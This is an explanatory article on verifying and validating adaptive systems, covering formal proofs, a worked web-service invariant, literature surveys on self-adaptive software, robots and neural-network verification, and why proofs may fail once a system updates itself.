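# Verification and validation of adaptive systems, and why many methods cannot support provable claims about behaviour

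## What is an adaptive system, and what does it take to prove a claim about its behaviour?

An adaptive system changes its structure, parameters or behaviour during operation in response to what it observes. Examples include a flight controller that retunes itself after damage to a wing and a cloud service that rents more machines when traffic grows. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) also counts an adaptive thermostat. Engineers build such systems because they cannot foresee every operating condition, which also makes the systems hard to check. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) explains that civil aviation certification requires engineers to completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Part of an adaptive system's behaviour is determined only during operation.

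Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour its engineers require or forbid. Validation means checking that the specification and the system serve the intended purpose in the real setting. A system can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a shop's website may provably answer every request within two seconds, as specified, and still lose customers who leave after one. Researchers often use these terms more loosely. *On Evaluating Self-Adaptive and Self-Healing Systems using Chaos Engineering* (Naqvi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) notes that studies use "evaluation", "testing", "assurance", "verification" and "validation" with different and overlapping meanings.

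### Kinds of adaptation

The mildest kind of adaptation is switching among configurations that designers worked out in advance. In gain-scheduled flight control, for example, the controller looks up its gains (the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error) in a table, according to conditions such as airspeed. Its behaviour changes in flight, but the designers set every entry in the table before take-off.

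Other controllers tune their parameters as they run. In model reference adaptive control, the controller compares the aircraft's response with the desired response, given by a reference model, and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference. The values those gains will reach are not listed in a table beforehand. In online learning, the system keeps learning after deployment, which changes the deployed function itself. For example, a neural network in a flight controller may update its weights in flight. The distinction between tuning and online learning is not sharp, since weights are parameters too, but a designer usually knows what a gain does and seldom knows what one weight among thousands does.

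Some researchers do not count switching as adaptation. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), require an "active feedback process" and exclude systems that merely select from preconfigured parameters. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, treats gain scheduling as a partial form of adaptive control and reserves "truly adaptive" for systems with learning algorithms and online system identification, none of which had then been deployed commercially. The distinction matters for verification because an engineer can, at least in principle, check a table of preconfigured parameters entry by entry. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that predicting the performance of a system with active feedback requires knowing its learning history.

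A frozen network, meaning a trained network whose weights no longer change, is not adaptive in this sense. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this "learned AI" and separates it from "learning AI", which changes in the operating environment. A frozen network is still hard to verify, but engineers can assess it before use and assess each later version again. They cannot qualify every version of a learning implementation, so their safety case has to cover the learning process itself.

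### The managed part and the managing part

Software engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the ordinary work, and a managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) illustrates this with a network of battery-powered sensors in a building. The managed system reports who is present and which doors are locked, while the managing system keeps the network's energy use and packet loss low.

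The managing system typically runs a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The steps share a store of knowledge, which is the K in the usual abbreviation, MAPE-K. In a web service that adds servers when its response time rises, the monitor records response times and the number of servers. The analyser decides whether the service needs to change and compares the alternative configurations, which *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) calls adaptation options. The planner works out the steps to reach the chosen option, and the executor starts the new server and routes traffic to it. Customers and their traffic belong to the environment, which the managing system can observe but not control.

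This design has a useful limit. *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018) observes that a plain MAPE system usually cannot adjust its own loop. The system changes the number of servers without changing the rule for adding them.

### What a provable claim says

A provable claim is a statement about behaviour that follows by valid deduction from stated assumptions. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list the inputs to a formal verification procedure: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. The claim then has the form

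S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

which reads "S, running together with E, satisfies Φ". If the claim is false, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, an execution that violates Φ. E appears in the formula for a reason: *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that verifiers write it down to make explicit what they assume about the surroundings.

A method is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold of the model. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a method that always answered "not proved" would be sound. For safety, unsoundness is the worse failing, because an unsound method can give engineers a false answer, while an incomplete one can leave them without an answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example of a false property, that the function f(x) = x outputs at least 1 whenever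 x is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 refutes this property, so a sound method must never report it as proved. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) notes, following Rice (1953), that no general-purpose analysis of programs in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) can be both sound and complete. Tool builders therefore give up some completeness or restrict the kind of program their tools handle.

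Passing a test supports a much weaker claim than a proof does, because it shows only how the program behaved on the inputs tried. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers and is tested only on whether it returns True for 3. A program that returns True for every number would pass.

A statistical claim lies in between. It holds with a given confidence, based on samples drawn under stated conditions. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 one-minute traffic patterns independently from the distribution the web service will face, and the service meets its target on all of them. They can say with 95% confidence that it misses the target on fewer than 0.1% of such patterns, because a service with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of meeting the target on all 3,000 (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497). The claim doesn't rule out any particular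 failure, and it no longer applies if the traffic changes.

### Six conditions, on one small service

A provable claim about a running adaptive system needs all of the following:

1. a precise property;
2. a model with defined semantics, so that each part of it has one meaning;
3. a sound method;
4. a justified link from the model to the running system;
5. environment assumptions that hold;
6. preservation under adaptation, so that the claim survives each change the system makes to itself.

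The web service is simple enough for us to prove a property of it. Let L be the load in requests per second, split evenly over n servers. In the model, response time rises with the load on each server. It is one second at 80 requests per second per server and two seconds at 100, and beyond that requests pile up. Once a minute, the managing system reads the response time and, if it is above one second, adds a server, which takes its share of the load at once. It never removes a server. The service starts with two servers and a load of at most 200. The assumptions about the environment are that L rises by at most 40 in any minute and that the provider always has another server to rent. The property to prove is that response time never exceeds two seconds, which means that L ≤ 100n at all times.

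The proof has two cases. If the response time at a check is one second or less, then L ≤ 80n. A minute later L is at most 80n + 40, which is no more than 100n because n is at least 2. If the response time is above one second, the service adds a server, and a minute later L is at most 100n + 40, which is less than 100(n + 1). So L ≤ 100n is an invariant, because it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. On paper, all six conditions are met, and we can now remove them one at a time.

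A claim about a system's behaviour can be proved only if it states a precise property. "The service stays fast" could mean that the average response time stays under two seconds, but a service would meet that requirement even if it answered 99 requests in half a second each and the hundredth in a minute, because its average would be about 1.1 seconds. For learned components, the gap between the informal requirement and a precise property can be much wider. Seshia and colleagues ask, for example, what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects on the road.

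If a model's semantics are undefined, the same claim can be true under one reader's interpretation and false under another's. Suppose the engineers have only a diagram with an arrow labelled "add server", which doesn't specify how the load is distributed afterwards. One engineer assumes it spreads evenly over all the machines. Another assumes each customer stays on the server where they began. Under the second reading, two old servers may go on carrying 100 requests each while the third is nearly idle, and any increase in requests from the old customers breaks the two-second limit.

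An unsound method can report a false property as proved even when the model is good. If the company launches with one server instead of two, the property is false. At a load of 80 requests per second, the response time is exactly one second, so the service does not add a server, and a minute later the single server receives 120 requests per second. A team that simulated ten thousand load curves from quiet days could easily miss that rise in load and report the property as proved.

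A mismatch between the model and the running system is harder to notice. Real servers need time to start. Say it takes a minute, with two servers running and a load of 160. The service adds no server at that check. At the next check the load is 200 and the service orders a third server, but before that server is ready the load reaches 240, or 120 on each machine. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a service whose servers start instantly, and this company's servers don't. Neural network verification has the same gap. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that verifiers which correctly bound a network's full-precision output need not bound the output of the deployed network, because its arithmetic depends on the precision and order of floating-point operations. They built networks that detect such features of the deployment environment, and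 these networks misled every verifier they tested.

Environment assumptions fail when something happens outside E. For example, if a newspaper links to the shop, the load may jump from 150 to 600 within a minute, and the theorem, though still true, no longer applies. One could weaken the assumption to allow any jump, but then no rule that adds one server a minute can satisfy the property. Seshia and colleagues describe a related problem with self-driving cars, where an environment model broad enough to include everything that might happen is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), perhaps the most salient difference between robots and traditional software is that a robot's designer knows its environment only in part, whereas engineers define the correctness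 of traditional software against a fixed and known machine model.

The remaining requirement is preservation under adaptation. Adding a server is an adaptation, but it doesn't invalidate the proof because the model already includes it as a step. Suppose the managing system also has an online learner that adjusts the trigger to reduce server rent. After a month, it has raised the trigger from one second to the response time that servers reach at 90 requests per second each. Two servers handling a total of 180 requests per second no longer set off the trigger, so 40 more bring each server to 110 and break the invariant. The model was accurate when the proof was done, and traffic stayed within its limits, but the proof covered only the original trigger. To cover the learner, the engineers would have to show that every update it can make preserves the invariant, which is a separate and usually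 harder task.

### No agreed definition of the class

So far the proof has concerned one service. A theorem about self-adaptive systems in general would need a definition of the class, and Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025) searched the literature for one in *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*. They gathered 1,493 papers and kept 314 as relevant, the latest from 2021. Of these, 175 gave neither a definition nor an intuitive account, 130 gave an informal definition, and nine tried to define such systems formally.

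None of the nine definitions is in wide use, and Petrovska and colleagues look for the reasons in what they leave out. Only one, by Bucchiarone and Mongiello in 2019, explicitly defines what it means for a system to adapt, and only for ensembles of cooperating components. Two others specify the MAPE loop and assume that the managed system will adapt as a result. Four rely on collaboration, distribution, decentralisation or ensembles, though a single program can adapt by itself. None deals with uncertainty, even informally, which surprised the reviewers because uncertainty is the usual reason given for building these systems. The definitions also have little notation in common.

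These criticisms of the definitions are fair, but they don't show why other researchers passed the definitions over, and the review did not collect their reasons. Its selection rules also excluded papers focused on verification, validation or testing, and papers on control theory, where formal definitions might be expected. For example, *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2019) defines self-adaptation formally but is not among the nine.

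One of the nine definitions, by Bruni and colleagues in 2012, calls a program self-adaptive if it can rewrite its own "control data" while running. Petrovska and colleagues object that the definition leaves unclear which data those are. The web service is self-adaptive if the number of servers counts as control data, but not if it counts as ordinary data. The review does not draw the consequence for theorems, but it seems hard to avoid. A theorem about "every self-adaptive system" covers only the systems that meet its author's definition, and anyone who wants to use it under another definition must first show that their system meets the original one. Because none of the nine definitions represents uncertainty, a theorem built on any of them would also have to include its own model of the environment. The proof about the web service used only S, E and Φ, and did not depend on whether the service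 counts as self-adaptive.

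## What have surveys of the field found?

The web service was easy to prove things about because its model is so small. Researchers have surveyed work on more realistic systems since at least 2004. Most of the surveys report some obstacle to using formal work to support claims about a running system, but the obstacles differ. Most do not go as far as concluding that many methods cannot support provable claims.

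### Self-adaptive software up to 2011

In 2004 Bradbury and colleagues compared 14 formal approaches to specifying self-managing systems. The approaches used graphs, logic or process algebra, a family of notations for processes that run side by side and interact. According to *A Survey of Formal Methods in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2012), Bradbury's group assessed how well each approach could specify such systems and concluded that the approaches needed more expressive power and better scalability. This finding is about describing adaptive systems and has little bearing on proofs, though engineers must be able to specify an adaptation before they can prove anything about it.

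Weyns and colleagues asked what researchers had used formal methods for. They started with 6,353 papers published from 2000 to 2011 in 16 conferences, workshops and journals, mostly in software engineering and self-adaptive systems. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "adaptive", "autonomic" and "self" left 1,027. A second search for formal terms, such as "automata", "Petri" and "temporal logic", left 489. Two researchers independently checked each of these, and the group kept 75. To qualify, a paper had to formalise at least part of a system and some of its properties, and the system's adaptation logic had to be at least partly separate from its ordinary functions.

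Of these 75 studies, 60.0% used formal methods for "reasoning", usually about a design. Weyns and colleagues explain in their closing section that this means discussion: "reasoning (read discussing)". Another 16.0% used model checking, an automatic search through the states of a model for a violation of a property, and 14.7% contained proofs. By the reviewers' count, only 23 studies used formal methods to provide evidence that a system had the properties of interest, while the other 52 contained formal notation but no formal result.

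For the web service, "reasoning" could mean writing L for the load and n for the number of servers, stating L ≤ 100n as the goal, and explaining in prose why a service that keeps adding servers should meet it. The notation is precise, but the explanation could easily leave out the launch with a single server, where the property is false.

The most popular modelling language, at 27.6%, was what the reviewers call regular algebra, meaning ordinary equations and set notation. Only 40.0% of the studies used a tool, and only one of those used it for a proof, so researchers presumably wrote the other proofs by hand. A proof by hand can be sound, but readers have to check it themselves. The figures for model checking are slightly inconsistent. The overall figure is 16.0% of 75 studies, which is twelve, but every model-checking study had a tool, and only 30.0% of the 30 studies with tools used them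 for model checking, which is nine. If nine is right, the number of studies with evidence falls from 23 to 20, which changes little.

Even the studies that provided evidence usually covered only one stage of a system's life. Two thirds of the 75 studies applied formal methods during development or maintenance, one third applied them during operation, and almost none did both. Weyns and colleagues identify one study that used formal results from the design to check the implementation. For the rest, a reader who wants to make a claim about the running system must establish that the results for the model also apply to that system.

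About half of the properties that researchers verified were traditional ones, such as safety (nothing bad happens) and the absence of deadlock. The other half seemed specific to self-adaptation, such as interference freedom, which means that different adaptations do not interfere with one another. The reviewers say that the properties in this second group need to be better understood.

Weyns and colleagues organise the properties by dividing a system's states into four zones: normal behaviour, undesired behaviour that calls for adaptation, the adaptation itself, and invalid states that the system should never enter. The web service enters the undesired zone when its response time passes one second and the invalid zone when it passes two. One kind of property holds if the system cannot get from normal behaviour into an invalid state. Another holds if the system gets from undesired behaviour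 back to normal through adaptation. The service satisfies the first but not always the second. Its response time may settle below one second at a steady load, but it can stay above one second for as long as the load keeps rising.

Weyns and colleagues end their survey with the remark most relevant to provable claims. They write that in many studies the authors introduce their own modelling constructs, and often take the soundness of these languages for granted without supplying the mathematics behind them. However, the reviewers don't count such studies or show that any particular language is unsound. Authors who leave out the mathematical foundations may still have them, but readers of many papers had no way to check whether the languages were sound.

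### Robots

Researchers have surveyed robots more often, though not every robot adapts. For *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) searched the first five pages of Google Scholar results on one day in May 2018. They examined 156 papers from 2007 to 2018 and kept 63. Model checking was by far the most common approach, used in 32 papers, while three used theorem proving and three monitored the robot as it ran. The reviewers attributed this to convenience, because model checkers run automatically and an engineer can explain to a customer that the tool looks at every state. Theorem provers take much more expertise.

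A model checker's result applies only to the model, and the robot's surroundings are the hardest part to model. Luckcuck and colleagues describe three common ways of handling them. Some researchers check only the robot's decisions and ignore the environment. Others assume that the environment is fixed and known before deployment, which is false for a robot whose job is to map an unknown building. A third group replaces the environment with a component that supplies simple facts, such as whether something is in the way, and assumes those facts are correct. Each approach makes the proof depend on an assumption that may be false in the real world. The reviewers call the general problem the reality gap, meaning that models are never close enough to the world to guarantee that results carry over.

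Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues took 33 bugs that had appeared in field tests of a robot and reproduced all but one in a crude simulation of its environment. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that crude formal models might do as well. Such models could help find bugs, but they would not be enough for a proof, because a model that reproduces 32 known failures may still leave out the conditions that cause another.

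The size of the model is another obstacle, because a model checker has to explore every state, and the number of states multiplies with each component the engineers add. For one domestic assistant robot, researchers needed about 10 gigabytes of memory to verify each safety property.

In a shorter companion paper, *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck and colleagues describe a limitation in the "last link", the step from the formal model to the program code. To be sure that the program implements the model, engineers need a formalised translation between the two. Without one, the web service could fail despite the proof, for example because a programmer made it compare the average response time over ten minutes with the one-second trigger, when the model uses the latest reading.

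The last link, from model to code, exists in some of the surveyed work. Some researchers use AJPF, a tool that checks a decision-making agent's program directly, so nobody has to translate a model into code for that part of the robot. Others generate robot software from a formal model. But the reviewers found that tools rarely work together and that researchers seldom share their models, code or realistic case studies, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine the link even where it exists.

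Luckcuck and colleagues list adaptive and reconfigurable robots as one of three challenges that come from a robot's internal design, and they say that ensuring the safety of reconfigurable systems needs much more work. By their descriptions, at least six of the 63 papers deal with adaptive systems. Many of the others concern robots that make their own decisions but are not necessarily adaptive.

Two members of the same team worked on a larger survey six years later, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025). It collected 20,764 records for 2007 to 2024 and narrowed them to 181 papers. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification, 18 used theorem proving and 32 used formal synthesis, in which a tool builds a plan or controller from a specification. A paper could count under more than one heading, and 31 combined different formal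 approaches. Separately, 31 papers included learned components, with no more than six in any one year.

Azaiez and colleagues found that model checking still dominates, and that researchers have made more use of runtime verification since 2013 and of theorem proving in recent years. Only six papers stopped at a formal specification. The reviewers mention that large systems and changing environments are hard for formal methods, and that formal results may not match what regulators expect. They neither assess whether the verification in the 181 papers was sound nor conclude that it fell short.

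The 12 model-checking studies out of 75 in the 2012 survey can't be compared directly with these 130 out of 181, because the two surveys selected papers differently. Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, and they warn that this may have inflated the counts. Weyns and colleagues searched for formal notations, so they included papers that wrote down an automaton without verifying it. The surveys also covered different classes of systems. Some of the increase in model checking may well be real, but these two figures are not enough to measure it.

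Araujo and colleagues (2023) reviewed 195 studies of testing, validation and verification in robotics. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that formal models and generic measures of test adequacy dominate the research. The field lacks measures specific to robotics, common benchmarks and evidence from industry, according to the same summary, so there can be little evidence of how the methods perform in practice even where formal models are plentiful.

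Chur and colleagues mapped 247 papers on robot testing onto the techniques in international software testing standards. Their search for papers containing the words "robot" and "test" gave 21,068 results, which they screened by title and abstract to find those about testing robots. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 50% of a trial set of 60 titles, so the team excluded only obviously irrelevant papers at that stage. Agreement on abstracts was better, at 71% of 160, but the choice of papers was still somewhat subjective.

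The sample included 43 papers on testing in simulation but only three on unit tests, which check a single piece of software by itself. The team found no robotics papers on statement testing, which requires tests to run every line of code, or on branch, decision or data-flow testing, which set related coverage targets. The team concluded that robot testing is often ad hoc and depends on the developers' experience. Without a defined measure of coverage, a developer can't easily tell whether a robot has been tested enough.

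Testers also face the oracle problem, which is how to know the correct outcome of a test. A robot may have several acceptable ways to pass a pedestrian, and the requirements may not specify which ways are wrong. A verifier needs the same missing information, stated as a precise property, to prove that the robot behaves correctly. The ad hoc testing that Chur and colleagues criticise does not attempt such a proof, and would not provide one even if it followed the standards.

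### Learned components

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed papers from 2020 to June 2025 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. They searched four digital libraries, found 916 papers and kept 46. To be included, papers had to present original empirical research and explicitly mention "formal verification" or "formal methods". They excluded work on autonomous systems in general and work on verifying code written by a machine-learning model. The largest group of papers concerns neural networks used as controllers.

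The first gap they report is scale. The papers deal with small or medium-sized networks and often don't quantify how running time grows. Many evaluations use small benchmarks from one domain, without validating the methods in real-world settings. Newcomb and Ochoa add that, in model checking, an abstraction of a neural network may miss some of what the real network does. This is a version of the last link, since a proof about the abstraction holds for the network only if the abstraction covers all of the network's behaviour.

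None of this means that the methods are unsound, and the review includes some that come with guarantees. Choi and colleagues (2025), for example, verify recurrent networks, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. They make a separate copy of the recurrent layer for each time step, which turns the network into an ordinary one without loops, and then compute the set of outputs it can reach. They guarantee soundness and completeness, but only for the chosen number of time steps, and the resulting network is much larger to analyse.

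The heading "formal methods" also covers claims of different strengths. Newcomb and Ochoa include work by Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), who run many simulations of a system with a neural controller and compute, with high confidence, an upper bound on the risk that it violates its specification. This result is a statistical claim, so not all 46 papers are examples of proof.

Nearly all the methods in the review apply after training has finished, so they suit a frozen network but not one that keeps learning in operation. One paper in the sample, by Guissouma and colleagues (2023), addresses a model that changes after deployment. Retrained versions run in a vehicle alongside the active version, and one of them takes over when monitoring shows that it is safer or more robust. This method relies on observation and does not prove that the next version is safe.

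### What developers reported

The surveys so far count publications, and engineers don't publish most of what they do. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues asked developers directly in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*. The paper came out in 2025, but its anonymous questionnaire ran from April to June 2019. Of the 129 people who responded, 110 went past the first question. The questions on verification and validation came near the end, and most of them received only 32 to 37 answers each.

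Those who did answer relied mainly on testing and inspection. For autonomous components, the most common methods were testing in simulation (20%), unit and integration testing (19%) and manual reviews (18%). Automated analysis of models came last, at 3%. Respondents could choose several methods, and the percentages look like shares of all choices rather than of respondents, because the published figures for a similar question about how a system handles errors add up to about 100%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages, and more than 20% of respondents may have tested in simulation.

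Of 32 respondents, 56% said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functionality, 22% said they had not, and 22% said the question did not apply. Developers wrote requirements for autonomous components in natural language more than twice as often as in a formal specification. Only 24% of 33 respondents had used tools to verify or validate their models. Developers can test a system thoroughly with natural-language requirements, but to prove something about it, they would first have to turn those requirements into precise properties.

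Chur and colleagues found that unit testing hardly appears in published research on robots, yet unit and integration testing was one of the most common methods among the developers who answered the questionnaire. The two samples differ in date and domain, with 40% of the questionnaire's respondents coming from the space industry. Even so, a lack of papers on a technique is weak evidence that developers don't use it. Researchers may consider unit testing too ordinary to write about.

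Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers select themselves and that people misremember, but they believe these individual biases cancelled out among more than 100 respondents. This is doubtful for the questions on verification, which about a third as many people answered. Even a larger sample would give biased results if developers tend to overstate how carefully they check their work, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

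Their conclusion is also more optimistic than the others. They hold that industry has successfully developed safety-critical systems with substantial autonomy, and that full autonomy for some tasks was within reach of existing software technology. This is compatible with a lack of proofs, because companies can build working systems and collect good evidence for them without making a provable claim. The systems were also easier to analyse than many are now, since only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning.

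### Do the surveys share a conclusion?

The table compares the literature surveys by the problems they report. A dash means that the survey, or the summary of it, does not report the problem as a deficit. The reviewers may not have looked for it.

| Survey | Formal notation without proof | Undefined semantics | No link to code | Poor scaling | Weak empirical validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
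| Bradbury and colleagues (2004) | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Weyns and colleagues (2012) | 52 of 75 studies | Foundations often missing, no count | Results rarely carried from design to code | – | Few models and results made public |
| Luckcuck and colleagues (2019) | – | – | Yes, the "last link" | Yes, in model checking | Few realistic case studies shared |
| Araujo and colleagues (2023) | – | – | – | – | Gaps in benchmarks and industrial evidence |
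| Azaiez and colleagues (2025) | – | – | – | Named as a challenge | – |
| Chur and colleagues (2026) | – | – | – | Yes, in simulation and field tests | Ad hoc tests, results hard to compare |
| Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) | – | – | Abstractions may miss network behaviour | Small or medium networks | Little real-world validation |

The most widely shared complaints, about scaling and empirical validation, have the least bearing on whether a proof is valid. A sound method that works only on small networks still supports provable claims about small networks. Field trials can reveal that a proof's assumptions were wrong, but they don't make its deductions more valid. The two problems that would undermine a proof itself, or show that none exists, appear in the table only for the 2012 survey. The missing link to code is an intermediate case, because the proof remains valid but can't be applied to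 the running system.

The surveys support the conclusion that in much of the published work, something needed for a provable claim about a running system is missing or not shown. They do not collectively conclude that the methods are unsound. The gap varies by branch of the field. In early work on self-adaptive software, it was often the proof itself. In robotics, it was more often the connection between a verified model and the robot. For learned components, the surveys point to problems of size and realism.

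Even this weaker conclusion has less support than seven independent rows would give it, because some of the surveys are related. The 2025 robotics survey shares two authors with the 2019 one, explicitly builds on it and covers its whole period again. Weyns and colleagues took some of their search terms from Bradbury's survey. The 2012 and 2025 surveys may also include some of the same papers, which would then be counted twice. Both cover the years 2007 to 2011, and the SEAMS conference on self-adaptive systems supplied 20.0% of the studies in the 2012 survey and is among the five most common venues in the 2025 one.

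The searches also missed work, some of which probably contains proofs. Luckcuck and colleagues left out techniques based on systems of differential equations, except as part of hybrid approaches, and control engineers commonly use such equations in their stability proofs. Newcomb and Ochoa required a paper to mention testing or traditional verification, so their search would have missed a paper that proved a property of a network without mentioning either. Azaiez and colleagues could reach papers in the publisher Springer's library only through Google Scholar, where their export tool stopped at 999 results. Springer's library supplied 22 of the 46 papers in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, so Azaiez and colleagues could have missed many papers.

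The strongest finding, the count of 23 studies out of 75, is about fifteen years old. It covers papers published by the end of 2011, before most of the work on verifying neural networks, so it is a dated guide to the current state of adaptive systems. The later surveys don't replace it, because they cover robots and learned components and used different rules for selecting papers.

A more basic limitation is that these reviewers sorted papers by method without checking whether the methods are sound. That would take different work, such as rechecking proofs, examining the semantics of each modelling language or running the verifiers on cases designed to expose errors. Newcomb and Ochoa did score their papers for quality, but their checklist covers matters such as clear aims, replicability and credible findings, not whether a proof is correct. A survey of this kind would have counted the neural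 network verifiers that Szász and colleagues fooled as formal verification. Sorting by method can also undervalue a paper, since one in the "reasoning" category of the 2012 survey might contain an informal argument that someone could quickly turn into a proof.

The main tallies of Weyns, Luckcuck, Azaiez and Newcomb and their colleagues count the papers that used model checking or theorem proving. They don't separate proofs about one fixed configuration from proofs that a property survives every change the system can make to itself, which is the condition most particular to adaptive systems. For the web service, a paper that verified the original trigger would count the same as one that verified every trigger the online learner could choose.

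## Why can a proof made before deployment stop holding when the system adapts?

A proof about one configuration assumes that everything defining that configuration is fixed. The proof about the web service, for example, assumed that its one-second trigger was fixed.

If a system can change its configuration, engineers can either prove the property again after every change or prove in advance that no permitted change can break it. Repeating the proof is practical when changes are rare, as when a company retrains a network and verifies the new version before release. If a controller adjusts itself many times a second, there is no time to repeat the proof, so its engineers need the proof in advance.

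### Preservation under updates

The kind of induction that proved the web service's invariant also works for changes of configuration. Let c₀ be the configuration at launch and P the property. Suppose that

1. P holds for c₀, and
2. whenever P holds for a configuration c, it also holds for every configuration that a permitted update can produce from c.

Then P holds after any number of updates, in any order. The engineers need to know which updates the system can make, but they don't need to predict which ones it will make.

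The second requirement can fail even in a small controller that multiplies a measurement x by a gain k to produce an output u = kx. The sensor reports only values from −5 to 5, and the output must stay between −10 and 10 to avoid damaging a motor. At launch k = 1, so the output stays between −5 and 5 and the property holds.

Suppose a learner then raises the gain by 0.1 at a time. After ten updates k = 2, and the largest possible output is exactly 10. The eleventh update makes k = 2.1, so a measurement of 5 produces an output of 10.5. All eleven updates were the same size, and an engineer who rechecked the controller after each of the first ten would have found nothing wrong. The induction fails because one permitted update, from 2 to 2.1, takes the controller from a configuration that has the property to one that does not.

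The engineers can repair the proof by projecting the gain onto the interval from 0 to 2, which means the controller replaces any proposed gain outside the interval with the nearest value inside it. The gain starts in the interval and no update can take it out, so the output never exceeds 2 × 5 = 10 in size. This argument holds for every sequence of updates, regardless of how the learner chooses them, so it applies equally to a neural network and a random number generator.

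The projection prevents the controller from using a gain of 2.5, even if the motor later needs it. The property also doesn't guarantee useful control, because a learner that sets the gain to zero satisfies it while controlling nothing. Finally, the proof assumes that measurements stay between −5 and 5 whatever the gain is. That is reasonable if x comes from something the controller can't influence, such as the outside temperature, but most controllers change the quantity they measure.

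### Many configurations, and the switches between them

Checking every configuration before launch avoids the need for induction, but it is practical only when there are few of them, as with a short table of preconfigured gains. A system with n independently switchable features has 2ⁿ configurations, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. At one second per check, twenty features take 12 days and thirty take 34 years. Learned parameters create far more configurations, because a single 32-bit number has about four billion possible bit patterns and a small network has thousands of such numbers. The projection proof avoids this enumeration by treating the whole interval from 0 to 2 at once.

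Even checking every configuration would leave out the switches between them. With twenty features there are about a trillion ordered pairs of configurations, and a system can pass through an unsafe state while switching between two safe ones. Suppose a controller's output is u = ksx, where x is the sensor measurement and s is its scale factor. Configuration A has k = 2 and s = 1, and configuration B has k = 1 and s = 2. Both multiply the measurement by 2 and keep the output within 10. If the program switches from A to B by changing s before k, the multiplier is temporarily 4 and the output can reach 20. If it changes k first, the multiplier drops to 1 and the output stays within 5. A proof about A and B alone doesn't show which order is safe. Either the model has to include the intermediate states, or the program has to change both values in a single step.

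Instant switches can make errors grow too. Suppose a machine has two errors, p and q, and two modes. In mode A, each step sets p to twice q and then sets q to zero. In mode B, each step sets q to twice p and then sets p to zero. If the machine stays in either mode, both errors are zero after two steps, from any starting values. But if it starts with p = 0 and q = 1 and alternates between the modes, beginning with A, the nonzero error doubles at every step. After a step in A, p is 2. After a step in B, q is 4. After another step in A, p is 8, and the growth continues without limit.

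So a proof that each configuration is stable by itself doesn't show that a system switching among them is stable. Engineers also need an argument about the switching, such as one that relies on a limit on how often it can happen. In this example, requiring the system to stay in each mode for at least two steps is enough, because by then both errors are zero.

### Early work on online learning

In the early 2000s, NASA was experimenting with flight controllers containing neural networks that kept learning in flight, and researchers were asking how to verify them. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argued in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online adaptive systems, because these methods rely on assumptions that such systems don't meet. They proposed a framework for reasoning about these systems and gave preliminary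 results for some neural networks.

Mili spelled out the role of assumptions in a workshop paper with Frederick Sheldon. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, write every verification result in one form:

P(S ≥ R | A) = p

A proof shows that a program meets its specification with probability 1, provided that the proof's assumptions are true. A test campaign gives a lower probability, which also depends on assumptions. Testing assumes that the test conditions are at least as demanding as the operating conditions, while a proof assumes that the semantics it uses match the real operating environment.

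In this notation, S stands for one program, but after an online learner updates, the company is running another, and a result about S may not apply to it. Sheldon and Mili report widespread agreement that existing verification technology does not apply to online learners, because their function evolves over time and nobody can infer it from static analysis (examining the program without running it). This claim is too strong if it includes proofs by induction, because the controller with the projected gain is an online learner and its proof is entirely traditional. Engineers often can't work out what function a learner will end up with, but they may still be able to prove a limit that holds for every function it can reach.

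The West Virginia researchers also looked for proofs that learning itself is stable. Such proofs use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl behaves this way because friction removes energy and nothing adds it, so a marble released near the bottom stays near the bottom. If the number always falls until it reaches zero, the system also settles at the desired state.

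A Lyapunov function can show that the type of network NASA used settles down while it learns from a fixed set of data. But damage to the aircraft changes the data, so the assumption of fixed data fails just when the network has something new to learn. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* reports that the group's earlier research with formal methods had suggested that changes in the learning data significantly affect the system's behaviour.

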